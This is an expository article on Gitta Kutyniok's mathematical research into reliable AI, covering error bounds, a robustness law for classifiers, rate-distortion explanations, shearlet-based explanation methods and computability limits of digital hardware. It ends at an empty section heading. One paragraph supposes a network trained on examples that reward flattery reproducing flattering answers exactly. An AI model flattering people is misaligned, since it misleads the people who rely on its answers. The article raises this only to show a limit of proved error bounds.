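# Gitta Kutyniok's work on the mathematical foundations of reliable AI

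## What does it mean to treat the reliability of AI as a mathematical problem?

Gitta Kutyniok is a German mathematician who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, especially neural networks, the systems behind today's image recognisers and chatbots. Since October 2020, Kutyniok has held the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at LMU Munich. Kutyniok's research group belongs to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which is run jointly by LMU and the Technical University of Munich. MCML's *Research Group Gitta Kutyniok* page lists two aims for the chair: to understand AI mathematically and to apply AI to mathematical problems. The work on reliability falls mostly under the first aim.

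Kutyniok earned a doctorate at Paderborn in 2000 and held a chair at TU Berlin from 2011 to 2020 before moving to Munich, according to the *Curriculum Vitae of Gitta Kutyniok*. The early work was in applied harmonic analysis, which breaks signals into simple building blocks so that a few of them reproduce the signal closely. Wavelets are the best-known blocks. Kutyniok worked a good deal on shearlets, which are elongated and slanted and so capture the edges in an image with few terms. This background is relevant to neural networks because harmonic analysts ask how many blocks it takes to approximate a function to a given accuracy, and one can ask the same about the connections in a network. Imaging, where shearlets are used, also took up neural networks early. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (Kutyniok, 2022), a survey that grew out of a lecture at the International Congress of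 Mathematicians, suggests that imaging may have been the first area of mathematics to do so. Learning from examples is appealing in imaging because nobody has a precise mathematical model of what an image is.

### The network as a formula

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, shifts the sum by a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function ρ. The usual choice for ρ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, ρ(x) = max{0, x}, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Many neurons side by side form a layer. In matrix notation a layer first computes T(x) = Wx + b, an affine map with weights W and biases b, and then applies ρ to every entry. A network with three layers is the function

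Φ(x) = T₃(ρ(T₂(ρ(T₁(x))))).

Large networks have more layers, and more complex ones, but the principle is the same, which is why Kutyniok calls a neural network "a purely mathematical object".

Training means choosing the weights and biases. Developers collect examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs with the desired outputs, pick a loss function, such as the squared difference, that measures how far Φ(xᵢ) is from yᵢ, and minimise the sum of the losses. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the sum. Developers hold back some of the examples to test the network afterwards. Generalization is how well the network performs on data that was not used in training.

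A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into finitely many classes. In practice, the network computes one score per class and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Its output therefore jumps at the decision boundary, where the input crosses from one class into another.

### Three errors and two further questions

In her *Harvard Data Science Review* column *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, Kutyniok (2025) uses "reliability" and "trustworthiness" almost interchangeably. She begins with problems as varied as accidents with autonomous vehicles, hackable hospital systems, privacy violations and biased decisions. She then narrows the topic, leaving out security and privacy, and makes the goal an error bound, a proved limit on how wrong a trained network can be.

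The 2022 survey has the inequality that organises the whole programme. Suppose a function g gives the right answer for every input. Write R(Φ) for the true error of a network, its average squared distance from g over all inputs, and R̂(Φ) for its error on the training examples. If Φ₀ is the network that training produced, then

R(Φ₀) ≤ [R̂(Φ₀) − min R̂] + 2 · max |R − R̂| + min R,

where the minima and the maximum run over all networks of the chosen architecture. Each term has its own research area.

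- The last term, min R, is the approximation error. Even the best network of this architecture may be unable to match g. Expressivity is the study of which functions an architecture can represent or approximate, and how well. Kutyniok considers it the furthest explored of the three areas.
- The bracket is the error of the learning algorithm. Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, because the loss has many valleys. Usually it ends up somewhere good, and mathematicians do not fully know why.
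- The middle term is the out-of-sample error, the gap between performance on the training examples and performance in general. It belongs to the theory of generalization.

The factor of two appears because the proof swaps true error for training error twice, once for the trained network and once for the best one.

A guarantee has to control all three terms for the same network, which is hard. A theorem on expressivity shows that a good network exists, but training may never reach it. Kutyniok says that researchers have error bounds in many settings, though often specialised ones.

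The inequality does not cover two further questions, explainability and fundamental limits. People often have to use a network without access to its training data, and they may still have to explain its decisions. Explainability research, including the rate-distortion explanations from Kutyniok's group, tries to identify the parts of an input that led to an output. Kutyniok adds that the explanations must be reliable too, which, according to the essay, people often ignore. The fundamental limits concern problems for which no algorithm on digital hardware can guarantee a given accuracy. Kutyniok suspects that analog hardware might do better.

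### Is mathematics the only way?

The essay ends with the strong claim that the unreliability of AI "can only be resolved by a deep mathematical understanding" of how networks train and decide.

Engineers rely on many things whose behaviour they cannot derive from first principles, and *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) treats AI in the same way. It defines a reliable system as one that performs its designed function for the intended period, and assesses reliability by analysing failures, choosing metrics and planning tests. Testing can also provide an error bound. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 fresh, independently drawn inputs, one can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on such inputs is below about 0.1%. The calculation requires no knowledge of the weights or of gradient descent, and for a large network the bound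 will often be tighter than any the theory of generalization can offer.

A good average result on random inputs gives little protection against an attacker who picks the input on purpose. Kutyniok's 2022 survey gives the example of stickers on a traffic sign that cause an autonomous vehicle to misread it, and no finite test covers every possible sticker. Monitoring can help with inputs that look unlike the training data. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kutyniok's group, describes a method that flags an input as unfamiliar when its gradient (the direction in which it would push the weights) falls outside the few directions typical of the training classes. For some inputs, the paper's theory can certify that the alarm is correct.

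So "only" is too strong, because a good test can measure average performance under familiar conditions without any theory of deep learning. Kutyniok's case is much more convincing for guarantees that cover every small change to an input, or inputs that an adversary chooses. It is also convincing for regulation, because if a law grants a "right to explanation" and nobody formally defines the term, companies can interpret it however suits them.

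Much of the attention in AI safety goes to a different question, whether a capable model pursues the goals its developers intend. The inequality does not address this question because it takes g as given. If the training examples reward flattery, then g assigns flattering answers, and a network with zero error reproduces them exactly. A proved error bound would not rule out this problem, because Kutyniok's sense of reliability assumes that somebody has already decided what the right answers are.

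### What an answer looks like

The older results concern expressivity. In *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017; journal version 2019), Bölcskei, Grohs, Kutyniok and Petersen proved a lower bound on the number of non-zero weights a network needs to approximate every function in a given class to a given accuracy. They also showed that networks attain this bound for every class of functions that wavelets, shearlets or similar systems approximate optimally, so networks match whichever of these systems is best for a given class. These results concern the best network that exists, which training may not find.

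*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a classifier must be to keep its answer the same when its input changes slightly. Kutyniok is the senior author of the paper, which was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

They build on an earlier theorem about regression, where the output is a number rather than a class. Solving n equations normally takes n unknowns, so a model with about as many parameters as training examples should be able to fit them. Real networks often have far more, which is known as overparameterization. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offered a reason the extra parameters may be necessary. Their paper measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For n noisy training examples,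 each consisting of d numbers, any model with p parameters that fits the data more closely than the noise warrants has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p).

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a model with 60,000 parameters, the formula gives √784 = 28, so up to constants and logarithmic factors the model must magnify some change 28-fold. Reducing that factor to about one takes nd = 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million, parameters. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that the true number is between one and ten million, because real images fill far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. In experiments by others, robust MNIST networks had between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robustly trained network for that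 task had at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative".

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a slowly changing function take almost the same value at almost all points. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1 with equal probability. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most of the data, so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). The probability that at least one function in a class of N fits them is then at most about N · exp(−nd/L²). With p parameters, each rounded to a fine grid, log N is roughly p, so a fit is extremely unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

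This argument fails for classifiers because their output jumps between labels, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Using the scores behind the classifier does not help either, because multiplying every score by 100 makes the Lipschitz constant 100 times larger without changing any decision.

von Berg and colleagues therefore measure distances among the inputs. The margin h(x) of an input x is its distance to the nearest input that the classifier f puts in a different class. The class stability of f is the average margin over the data distribution,

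S(f) = E[h(x)].

Since this is an average, a classifier can have high class stability and still leave some individual inputs right next to the boundary.

The main theorem bounds the Rademacher complexity of a finite collection F of two-class classifiers, a measure of how well the best member of F can match coin-flip labels. When it is low, a good fit to the training data is real evidence of good performance elsewhere. If every classifier in F has stability above S, the complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

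1/√n,  (√c/S) · √(p/(nd)),  2 · exp(−dS²/(8c)).

Here p is log |F|, which serves as the number of parameters and must be at least n, and c describes how tightly the data concentrate. Because S is in the denominator, a large collection of stable classifiers has the complexity of a smaller one. Extra parameters therefore need not hurt generalization, as long as stability grows along with them.

Read the other way round, the theorem becomes a law of robustness for classification. Let R* be the lowest true error rate that any classifier in F achieves. With high probability, every f whose training error is at least ε below R* satisfies

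S(f) < max{ (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)) }

for some absolute constant K, provided n is large enough. When p is about n, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/√d, so in high dimensions the typical input lies close to the boundary. Stability that does not shrink with the dimension requires p of order nd, the same as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

The two laws are linked because a stable classifier is a Lipschitz function away from its decision boundary. If an input's margin is at least S/2, any input with the other label is at least S/2 away, so the output goes from −1 to +1 with a slope of at most 4/S. The regression argument therefore applies to these inputs, while isoperimetry limits how many inputs lie near the boundary. This route alone gives a weaker law in which n√d parameters might be enough. In slides on an earlier version, von Berg and colleagues listed that gap among their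 concerns, along with the restriction to finite collections.

The conference paper deals with both, but it needs further assumptions. It closes the gap by using the signed distance to the boundary, which requires the space of possible inputs to be connected. Class stability is not enough for networks with real-valued weights, which form an infinite collection. For example, the classifiers sign(w · tanh(x)) with w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 have almost the same parameter but disagree on almost every input. For such collections, the paper divides the average size of the score by the score's Lipschitz constant. The resulting number is never larger than S(f), and it satisfies a law of the same order, nd.

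The law requires R* to be at least ε, meaning that the labels contain noise or that no classifier in the collection gets everything right. It does not apply to a clean task that some classifier solves perfectly. The law also assumes isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly on a sphere, but whether real images have a similar property is an open question. Finally, the law gives only a necessary condition for high stability, so a network with nd parameters can be highly stable but is not guaranteed to be.

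Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, 128 to 2,048 neurons wide, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, with widths of 128 to 1,024. Every network they compared had reached at least 99% accuracy on its training data. To estimate the margins, they ran several attack algorithms on the test images to find the smallest change that flips the class, up to a distance of 2.0. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images. On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. The size of the weights, a traditional predictor of generalization, tracked test accuracy much less closely.

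Among eight-layer networks on MNIST, stability initially fell as width grew, contrary to the expected trend. The suspected cause was training time, since longer training keeps increasing margins, and narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% while the widest had needed only two. When every network was given seven passes, stability rose with width across the whole range. The trend was less consistent on artificial Gaussian data. As higher variance weakened the concentration that the theorem relies on, stability stopped rising steadily with width and dropped for the widest networks.

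These experiments support the trend more strongly than they support the threshold. By a rough count, the widest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million weights, while 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each give nd ≈ 154 million, so none of those networks is large enough for full stability to be possible under the law. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 50%, which is poor for that dataset. The margins are also estimates, because a successful attack shows only that the boundary is no further away than the altered image. A closer crossing may exist, and computing the exact distance is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

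Other researchers have loosened the assumptions for regression. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption of the concentration property, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, including models with several outputs and datasets whose points depend on one another.

A more powerful architecture is not generally the safer choice. *Graph Representational Learning* (Maskey, Paolino et al., 2025), another ICLR 2026 paper co-authored by Kutyniok, tested a series of increasingly expressive networks on classifying graphs by the number of cycles they contain. The moderately expressive networks had the lowest test error, while the most expressive overfitted.

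## Which parts of an input explain a neural network's decision?

Most explanation methods for image classifiers produce a heat map that colours each pixel by its supposed importance for the output. By 2019 researchers had many such methods and judged them mainly by whether the highlighted pixels looked right to a person. This is a weak test because a network may recognise a duck partly by the water around it, and a heat map that correctly marked the water would look wrong. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen, Hauch and Kutyniok (2019), all then at TU Berlin, pointed out that nobody had formally defined when an input feature is relevant to a decision, and they proposed a definition.

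### Relevance as compression

The definition is based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how far one can compress a signal for a given loss of quality. Here the compressed signal is a part of the input, and the loss is the change in the network's output.

Let Φ be a classifier whose score lies between 0 and 1, and let x be an input with d components, such as pixels. Pick a set S of components and keep their values. Draw all the other components at random from a chosen fill-in distribution, and call the resulting input y. The distortion of S is the expected squared change in the score, halved:

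D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²].

If D(S) is close to zero, the components in S practically settle the output on their own. The rate-distortion function

R(ε) = min{ |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε. Such a smallest set is a rate-distortion explanation (RDE).

Suppose a classifier takes an input with three binary components and outputs 1 when "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" is true, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. The fill-in is uniform, so each replaced component is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

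| Kept components | Chance that the output stays 1 | D(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| x₁ | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₃ | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

If one keeps nothing, three of the eight possible inputs give 1, so the output changes with probability 5/8, and the distortion is half that, 5/16. If one keeps x₁, the output changes only when x₂ and x₃ are both 0, which has probability 1/4, so the distortion is 1/8. If one keeps x₁ and x₂, the output cannot change, so the distortion is 0. Hence R(1/8) = 1 and R(0) = 2.

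Keeping x₃ alone is worse than keeping nothing, because x₃ = 0 makes the original output less likely. So a larger set can have a higher distortion than a smaller one, which makes it harder to find a good set.

Shapley values, a popular alternative from game theory, divide the credit among the components instead of choosing a set. In this example they assign 5/12 to x₁, 7/24 to x₂ and −1/12 to x₃, which add up to 5/8, the difference between the actual score of 1 and the average score of 3/8. In a later paper from Kutyniok's group, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) prefer a set for images, since a single pixel means nothing to a person. They add that exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for inputs with 50 or more components, because the number of evaluations doubles with each added component.

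### Finding the smallest set

Exact rate-distortion explanations are also computationally intractable in general. For a yes/no classifier on binary inputs, a set S of input components is δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the other components are filled in uniformly at random, or equivalently if D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. Macdonald and colleagues' first theorem states that, for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k components exists is NP^PP-complete.

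The name NP^PP reflects a hard search with a hard check inside it. There are 2ᵈ possible sets to search, and such a search problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the check is also hard, because it requires counting how many of the exponentially many fill-ins leave the output unchanged. Counting questions like this belong to the class PP. Complexity theorists believe NP^PP is considerably harder than either NP or PP.

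The second theorem shows that even approximating the size of the smallest set is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do so within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this factor is about 4,000. The whole input is at most d times larger than the smallest set, so under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case than returning the whole input.

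The proof encodes a famous hard problem in a classifier: deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every entry in a long extra block is 1. The input consists entirely of ones, so the output is 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, keeping the variables that are 1 in that assignment is enough, because the construction uses several copies of each variable to make the randomised ones come out as 0 almost every time. If no assignment works, only the block can produce a 1, so a relevant set needs about as many components as the block has entries. The block can be made as long as needed, within polynomial limits, so even a crude estimate of the smallest set's size would be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

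Small ReLU networks can represent these classifiers, so the theorems apply to neural networks. But the classifiers are contrived, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain. The theorems rule out a general-purpose tool that always finds a nearly smallest explanation quickly.

Checking a given explanation is easier if a small error is allowed. The companion paper, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), considers a version in which the check need only distinguish a probability of at least δ from one of at most δ − γ. The complexity then falls to NP^BPP, where random sampling is enough for the check, although the smallest set remains just as hard to approximate. By a standard bound, only about 4,600 random fill-ins are needed to estimate D(S) to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many pixels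 the image has.

This matters for Kutyniok's later demand that explanations themselves be reliable. One can certify, at least statistically, that a set of input parts is sufficient for the decision, but not, in general, that it is close to the smallest such set. The set may therefore include many irrelevant parts.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021), a follow-up from outside the group, showed that the existence question drops to NP for decision trees. A solver for NP problems can then find a smallest set by binary search over its size. However, this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

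### The practical method

For neural networks, Macdonald and colleagues replaced the choice between keeping and dropping a component with a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. The randomised input becomes a mixture,

y = s · x + (1 − s) · n,

where n is random noise and the multiplication is component by component. They then minimise

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

by gradient descent. The second term is the sum of the scores, and a larger λ produces a sparser explanation.

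Each step needs the distortion, which depends only on the mean and variance of the output:

D(s) = ½ (Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½ Var[Φ(y)].

The method passes means and variances through the network instead of drawing many samples. It treats the values entering each layer as Gaussian. An affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian with a known mean and variance. The output of a ReLU is not Gaussian, but formulas give its mean and variance, and the method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same ones. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 leaves a ReLU with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. One version of the method ignores correlations between neurons, and another approximates them.

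In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues tested their method, RDE, on only 50 images each from MNIST and from STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. They compared it with seven other methods, including SHAP (based on Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input). For each method they ranked the pixels by relevance, started from a random image and restored the original pixels in order of rank. On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest with RDE. On STL-10, it also fell fastest with RDE at first, when few pixels had been restored, but RDE's distortion was not the lowest throughout. For a handwritten six, RDE highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight.

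RDE had an advantage in this comparison because it minimises distortion, which was also the score, while the other methods were designed for other aims. The result is still informative, since gradient descent on a relaxed problem with approximate variances could easily have failed to find good sets. But it shows that the optimisation works, and gives little evidence about whether the explanations help people understand the network. A better test of that would use networks whose decisions the experimenters can already explain, for example because they planted a misleading cue in the training data.

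### What should replace the missing parts?

An explanation also depends on the fill-in distribution. If exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is 1 in every real input to the three-component classifier, then with a realistic fill-in x₁ alone guarantees the output, and R(0) falls from 2 to 1. The uniform fill-in gives a different answer because it includes (1, 0, 0), an input that never occurs.

The same thing happens with images. A photograph in which noise replaces most pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's behaviour on such inputs may be more or less arbitrary. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues' black-box paper discusses in-painting, a remedy proposed by others in which a second neural network fills in the replaced pixels with plausible content. The paper also extends RDE to any differentiable model and to other descriptions of the input, such as the frequencies in a sound.

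One of its experiments examines a classifier for musical instruments. Every note has a magnitude (how strong each frequency is) and a phase (how the waves line up). For each instrument, Kolek and colleagues optimised the probability of keeping each of the two across all notes, and an in-painting network filled in whatever was missing. Guitars scored 0.0 for magnitude and 0.999 for phase, while strings scored 1.0 and 0.0. A low score does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, however. Mallet instruments scored low on both (0.005 and 0.217), probably because the distortion was small compared with the penalty even when the in-painter replaced the entire signal. λ may therefore need adjusting from case to case.

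In another experiment, a network estimated radio signal strength across a city from a few measurements and a map with some buildings missing. It correctly drew the shadow of one missing building. When the in-painter filled in all the unselected measurements, the explanation consisted mostly of measurements inside the shadow. When it filled in only 2.5% of them and left out the rest, the explanation also included measurements just in front of the building. The paper treats the two explanations as answering different questions. The first is how the network darkens the map, and the second is how it places both dark and bright areas. This is a reasonable way to handle the dependence on the fill-in, as long as anyone who presents an explanation also states which question it answers.

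In-painting has its own drawback, and the same group chose not to use it in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). If an in-painter always adds a car when it receives a traffic light, the explanation can leave out the car even if the classifier relies on the car. The small classifier has the same problem if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data. Given x₂ = 1, a good in-painter fills in x₁ = 1, so {x₂} has zero distortion, although the classifier can never output 1 unless x₁ = 1.

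Using noise risks testing the network on meaningless inputs, while in-painting can hide which features the network uses. Neither choice is right for every purpose. A company with a legal duty to explain its decisions could also abuse this choice by picking the fill-in that gives the most flattering explanation.

### From pixels to edges

Explanations made of separate pixels tend to look like scattered dots. CartoonX, the method in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, applies RDE to an image's wavelet coefficients instead. A few coarse wavelets can cover a large smooth area, but sharp detail takes many fine ones. The penalty on the number of coefficients therefore blurs everything except the details needed to keep the classifier's output roughly the same, leaving a simplified picture.

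On 100 random ImageNet photographs, Kolek and colleagues found that, while few coefficients were in place, distortion fell faster with CartoonX than with the original pixel version or the other methods they tested. CartoonX took 45.10 seconds per explanation, compared with 34.09 for the pixel version and 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, a method that needs only the network's gradients. Replacing the noise with zeros made the explanations much less meaningful, but four measures of distortion produced similar explanations.

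Some CartoonX pictures suggest why a network made its decision. One network classified a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX version the dog looks like a baby. The network may associate the man's pose with babies, and babies with diapers, but this is a viewer's interpretation of a blurred picture, and the distortion test cannot confirm it. Kolek and colleagues also show examples where the explanation makes no sense to a viewer.

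A mask can also introduce features that were never in the image, because an optimiser that can switch off individual pixels can create new edges. In one example, an unconstrained pixel mask produced an artificial barn, which kept the classifier's output at "barn" without explaining the classifier's decision. Earlier researchers prevented this by forcing masks to be smooth, but a smooth mask cannot separate an object from fine detail right next to it.

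In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) turned to shearlets, the elongated building blocks from Kutyniok's earlier work. Their method, ShearletX, masks shearlet coefficients and adds a penalty that removes the blur left by CartoonX. The paper includes a theorem that such masking cannot create new edges in a continuous image. At a point without an edge, the coefficients shrink very quickly as the shearlets get finer, and they still do after masking because a mask only multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1.

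The published proof assumes that the coefficients of the new image are exactly the masked ones. This is true for an orthonormal wavelet basis, which the paper covers in a separate theorem, but it may fail for shearlets. Shearlets are redundant, with 49 coefficients per pixel value in the digital version, so a masked list of coefficients may not be the shearlet coefficients of any image. The conclusion may well still hold, but the proof needs another step.

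Digital images also have a finest scale, so the experiments would matter even if the proof were complete. Kolek and colleagues defined a hallucination score, which is the number of edge pixels that appear only in the explanation divided by the number of edge pixels in the original image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, ShearletX created somewhat more artificial edges on average than smooth masks, but far fewer than unconstrained pixel masks. It kept more of the class probability per unit of retained image information than smooth masks did. The hallucination result is more convincing because the method does not optimise that score directly. The main drawback is that ShearletX takes 54.26 seconds per explanation, compared with 11.61 for a smooth mask.

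### Building the explanation into the classifier

All these methods explain a network after training. Information Pursuit instead builds a classifier that asks a series of questions about the input. At each step it selects the question whose answer should reveal most about the class, given the answers so far, and stops once it is confident enough. The questions and answers are the explanation. The algorithm comes from earlier work, which assumed that the answers are independent of one another once the class is known. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2022) drops that assumption. The underlying problem is to find the shortest explanation, on average, that keeps the loss of information about the class below ε. It resembles R(ε), with questions in place of pixels, and is also hard, so Information Pursuit approximates the solution by picking the best next question.

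Earlier versions of Information Pursuit relied on questions written by people or language models. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023, published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025), Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead select the questions during training from about 300,000 candidates. CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, supplies the answers. Training alternates between updating the questions and updating the networks that choose and use them. With ten questions per image, this alternating training reached 95.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.00% when the questions and networks were trained together.

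The method reached 88.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 88.03% of the best of four other classifiers that use human-readable concepts. To match those classifiers, the comparison used 128 questions per image and graded answers instead of yes/no answers. Kolek and colleagues consider yes/no answers essential, however, because a graded score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present.

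For a photograph of a jellyfish, the questions included whether it showed "spaghetti-like strands" (yes) and whether it resembled a UFO (yes). CLIP also wrongly answered yes to "anemone". Since the final classification depends only on the answers, they show what the classifier used. But nobody has explained why CLIP gave those answers, so part of the original problem remains. The approach also requires a new classifier and cannot explain a network already in use.

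Kutyniok described explainability in 2022 as "still a wide open field" from a mathematical standpoint, and her group has since extended its work to language models. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, a paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed a model with 1.7 billion parameters through 200 snapshots of its training in nine languages and found that it learned to copy words before it learned to translate them.

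## What can a digital computer not guarantee about a neural network?

The hardness results on explanations concern computing time. With enough time, a computer could try every set of pixels and find the smallest one that works. Other problems cannot be solved however long the computer runs. Kutyniok has studied these mainly with Holger Boche, an information theorist at the Technical University of Munich, and Adalbert Fono, a mathematician at LMU. They ask when a computer can produce an answer with a guaranteed bound on its error.

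### Computing with real numbers

The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. It has unlimited time and memory and never malfunctions, so it can compute anything that a real digital computer can.

A Turing machine cannot store all the digits of π, so it works with approximations. A real number x is computable if some program, given any k, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of x. The numbers π, e and √2 are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are only countably many programs.

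A function f is computable if an algorithm can approximate f(x) to within any error the user chooses, when it can request x to any accuracy it needs. Addition, multiplication and the ReLU are computable, so a trained ReLU network with computable weights is too.

Testing whether two numbers are equal is harder. Good enough approximations will eventually reveal any difference, but if the numbers are equal, no approximation can rule out a smaller difference. Reading the programs that produce the numbers does not help in general. For any program P, let z be 2⁻𐞥 if P stops after q steps, and 0 if P never stops. This number is computable, because running P for k steps is enough to find z to within 2⁻ᵏ. But deciding whether z = 0 would also decide whether P ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs.

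A function that jumps at an allowed input is therefore not computable. For example, an algorithm evaluating a function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0 would have to determine whether x is exactly 0 or just above it.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok often use a weaker notion, Banach-Mazur computability. A sequence of numbers is computable if a single program can approximate every member. A function is Banach-Mazur computable if it turns every computable sequence into a computable sequence. A single-valued function that is not Banach-Mazur computable is not computable in any usual sense.

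### Finding a network that exists

Expressivity theorems show that a good network exists, but not that an algorithm can find its weights from data and guarantee a bound on the error. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022; published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2023) examines this gap for image reconstruction.

An inverse problem has the form

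y = Ax + e.

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list of N numbers, and y is the list of m measurements. The matrix A describes the measuring device, and e is noise. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A encodes a Fourier transform. Measurements take time and money, so m is usually smaller than N, and infinitely many images fit the data.

Basis pursuit is a standard way to choose among them. It minimises ‖x‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, over all x with

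‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε.

Minimising this sum favours images with few non-zero entries. The relaxation parameter ε sets how far the image may deviate from the measurements. A related method, the square-root lasso, minimises λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂ instead.

Let Ξ be a map that assigns one minimiser to every pair (A, y). By the theorem, no Banach-Mazur computable function stays within 1/4 of Ξ on all inputs with ‖A‖ ≤ K and ‖y‖ ≤ 1, provided K is large enough. This holds for any matrix size with m < N and N ≥ 2, and for any ε between 0 and 1/4. For the lasso, with λ a fraction below 5/4, the distance is 1/8. If an input has several minimisers, the result holds whichever one Ξ assigns.

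The theorem rules out a single training procedure that takes any matrix A of a given size, along with some solved examples, and returns a network with guaranteed accuracy. An accurate algorithm could still exist for a particular matrix, such as that of a hospital scanner.

The argument also applies to the iterative solvers that engineers used before deep learning, because it does not depend on neural networks. Such a solver may well converge to the right answer, but Boche, Fono and Kutyniok show that no algorithm can determine, for every input, when to stop it with a guaranteed bound on the error.

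### Why the answer jumps

An example simpler than the construction in the proof shows the cause. Let A = (1, 1 + t), y = 1 and ε = 0.1. Basis pursuit then minimizes |x₁| + |x₂| over all pairs (x₁, x₂) for which x₁ + (1 + t)x₂ is at least 0.9. In the solution, only the entry with the larger coefficient is nonzero.

| t | Minimiser |
|---|---|
| −0.001 | (0.9, 0) |
| 0 | every mixture of (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) |
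| 0.001 | (0, 0.899) |

As t passes zero, the minimiser jumps from about (0.9, 0) to about (0, 0.9), a distance of 1.27. A continuous rule gives nearly the same output on both sides of zero, so near zero it must be wrong by at least about 0.64 on one side. The midpoint, (0.45, 0.45), keeps the larger of the two errors as small as possible. Computable functions are continuous on the computable numbers, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error.

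The halting problem comes in when t equals the number z defined above for a program P. If P stops, the minimiser has the form (0, x₂). If P never stops, t = 0 and the minimiser is the mixture that Ξ picks. Suppose this mixture is at least as close to (0.9, 0) as to (0, 0.9). Then, if P stops, an approximation accurate to within 0.1 would give clearly different outputs for t = z and t = 0. If P never stops, the outputs would be identical. Comparing them would therefore solve the halting problem. If Ξ picks a mixture closer to (0, 0.9), the same argument works with A = (1 + z, 1).

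The value 1/4 in the theorem comes from the construction and has no special meaning. Dividing the matrix in the example by ten makes the minimisers ten times larger, and the unavoidable error grows from 0.64 to 6.4. The error stays at about 71% of the minimiser's size.

If t were given as an exact fraction, a computer could check its sign. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok object that numbers such as π and √2 appear in most continuous problems, even when the inputs are fractions. Whether rounding every number solves the problem is a separate question.

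### The earlier theorem

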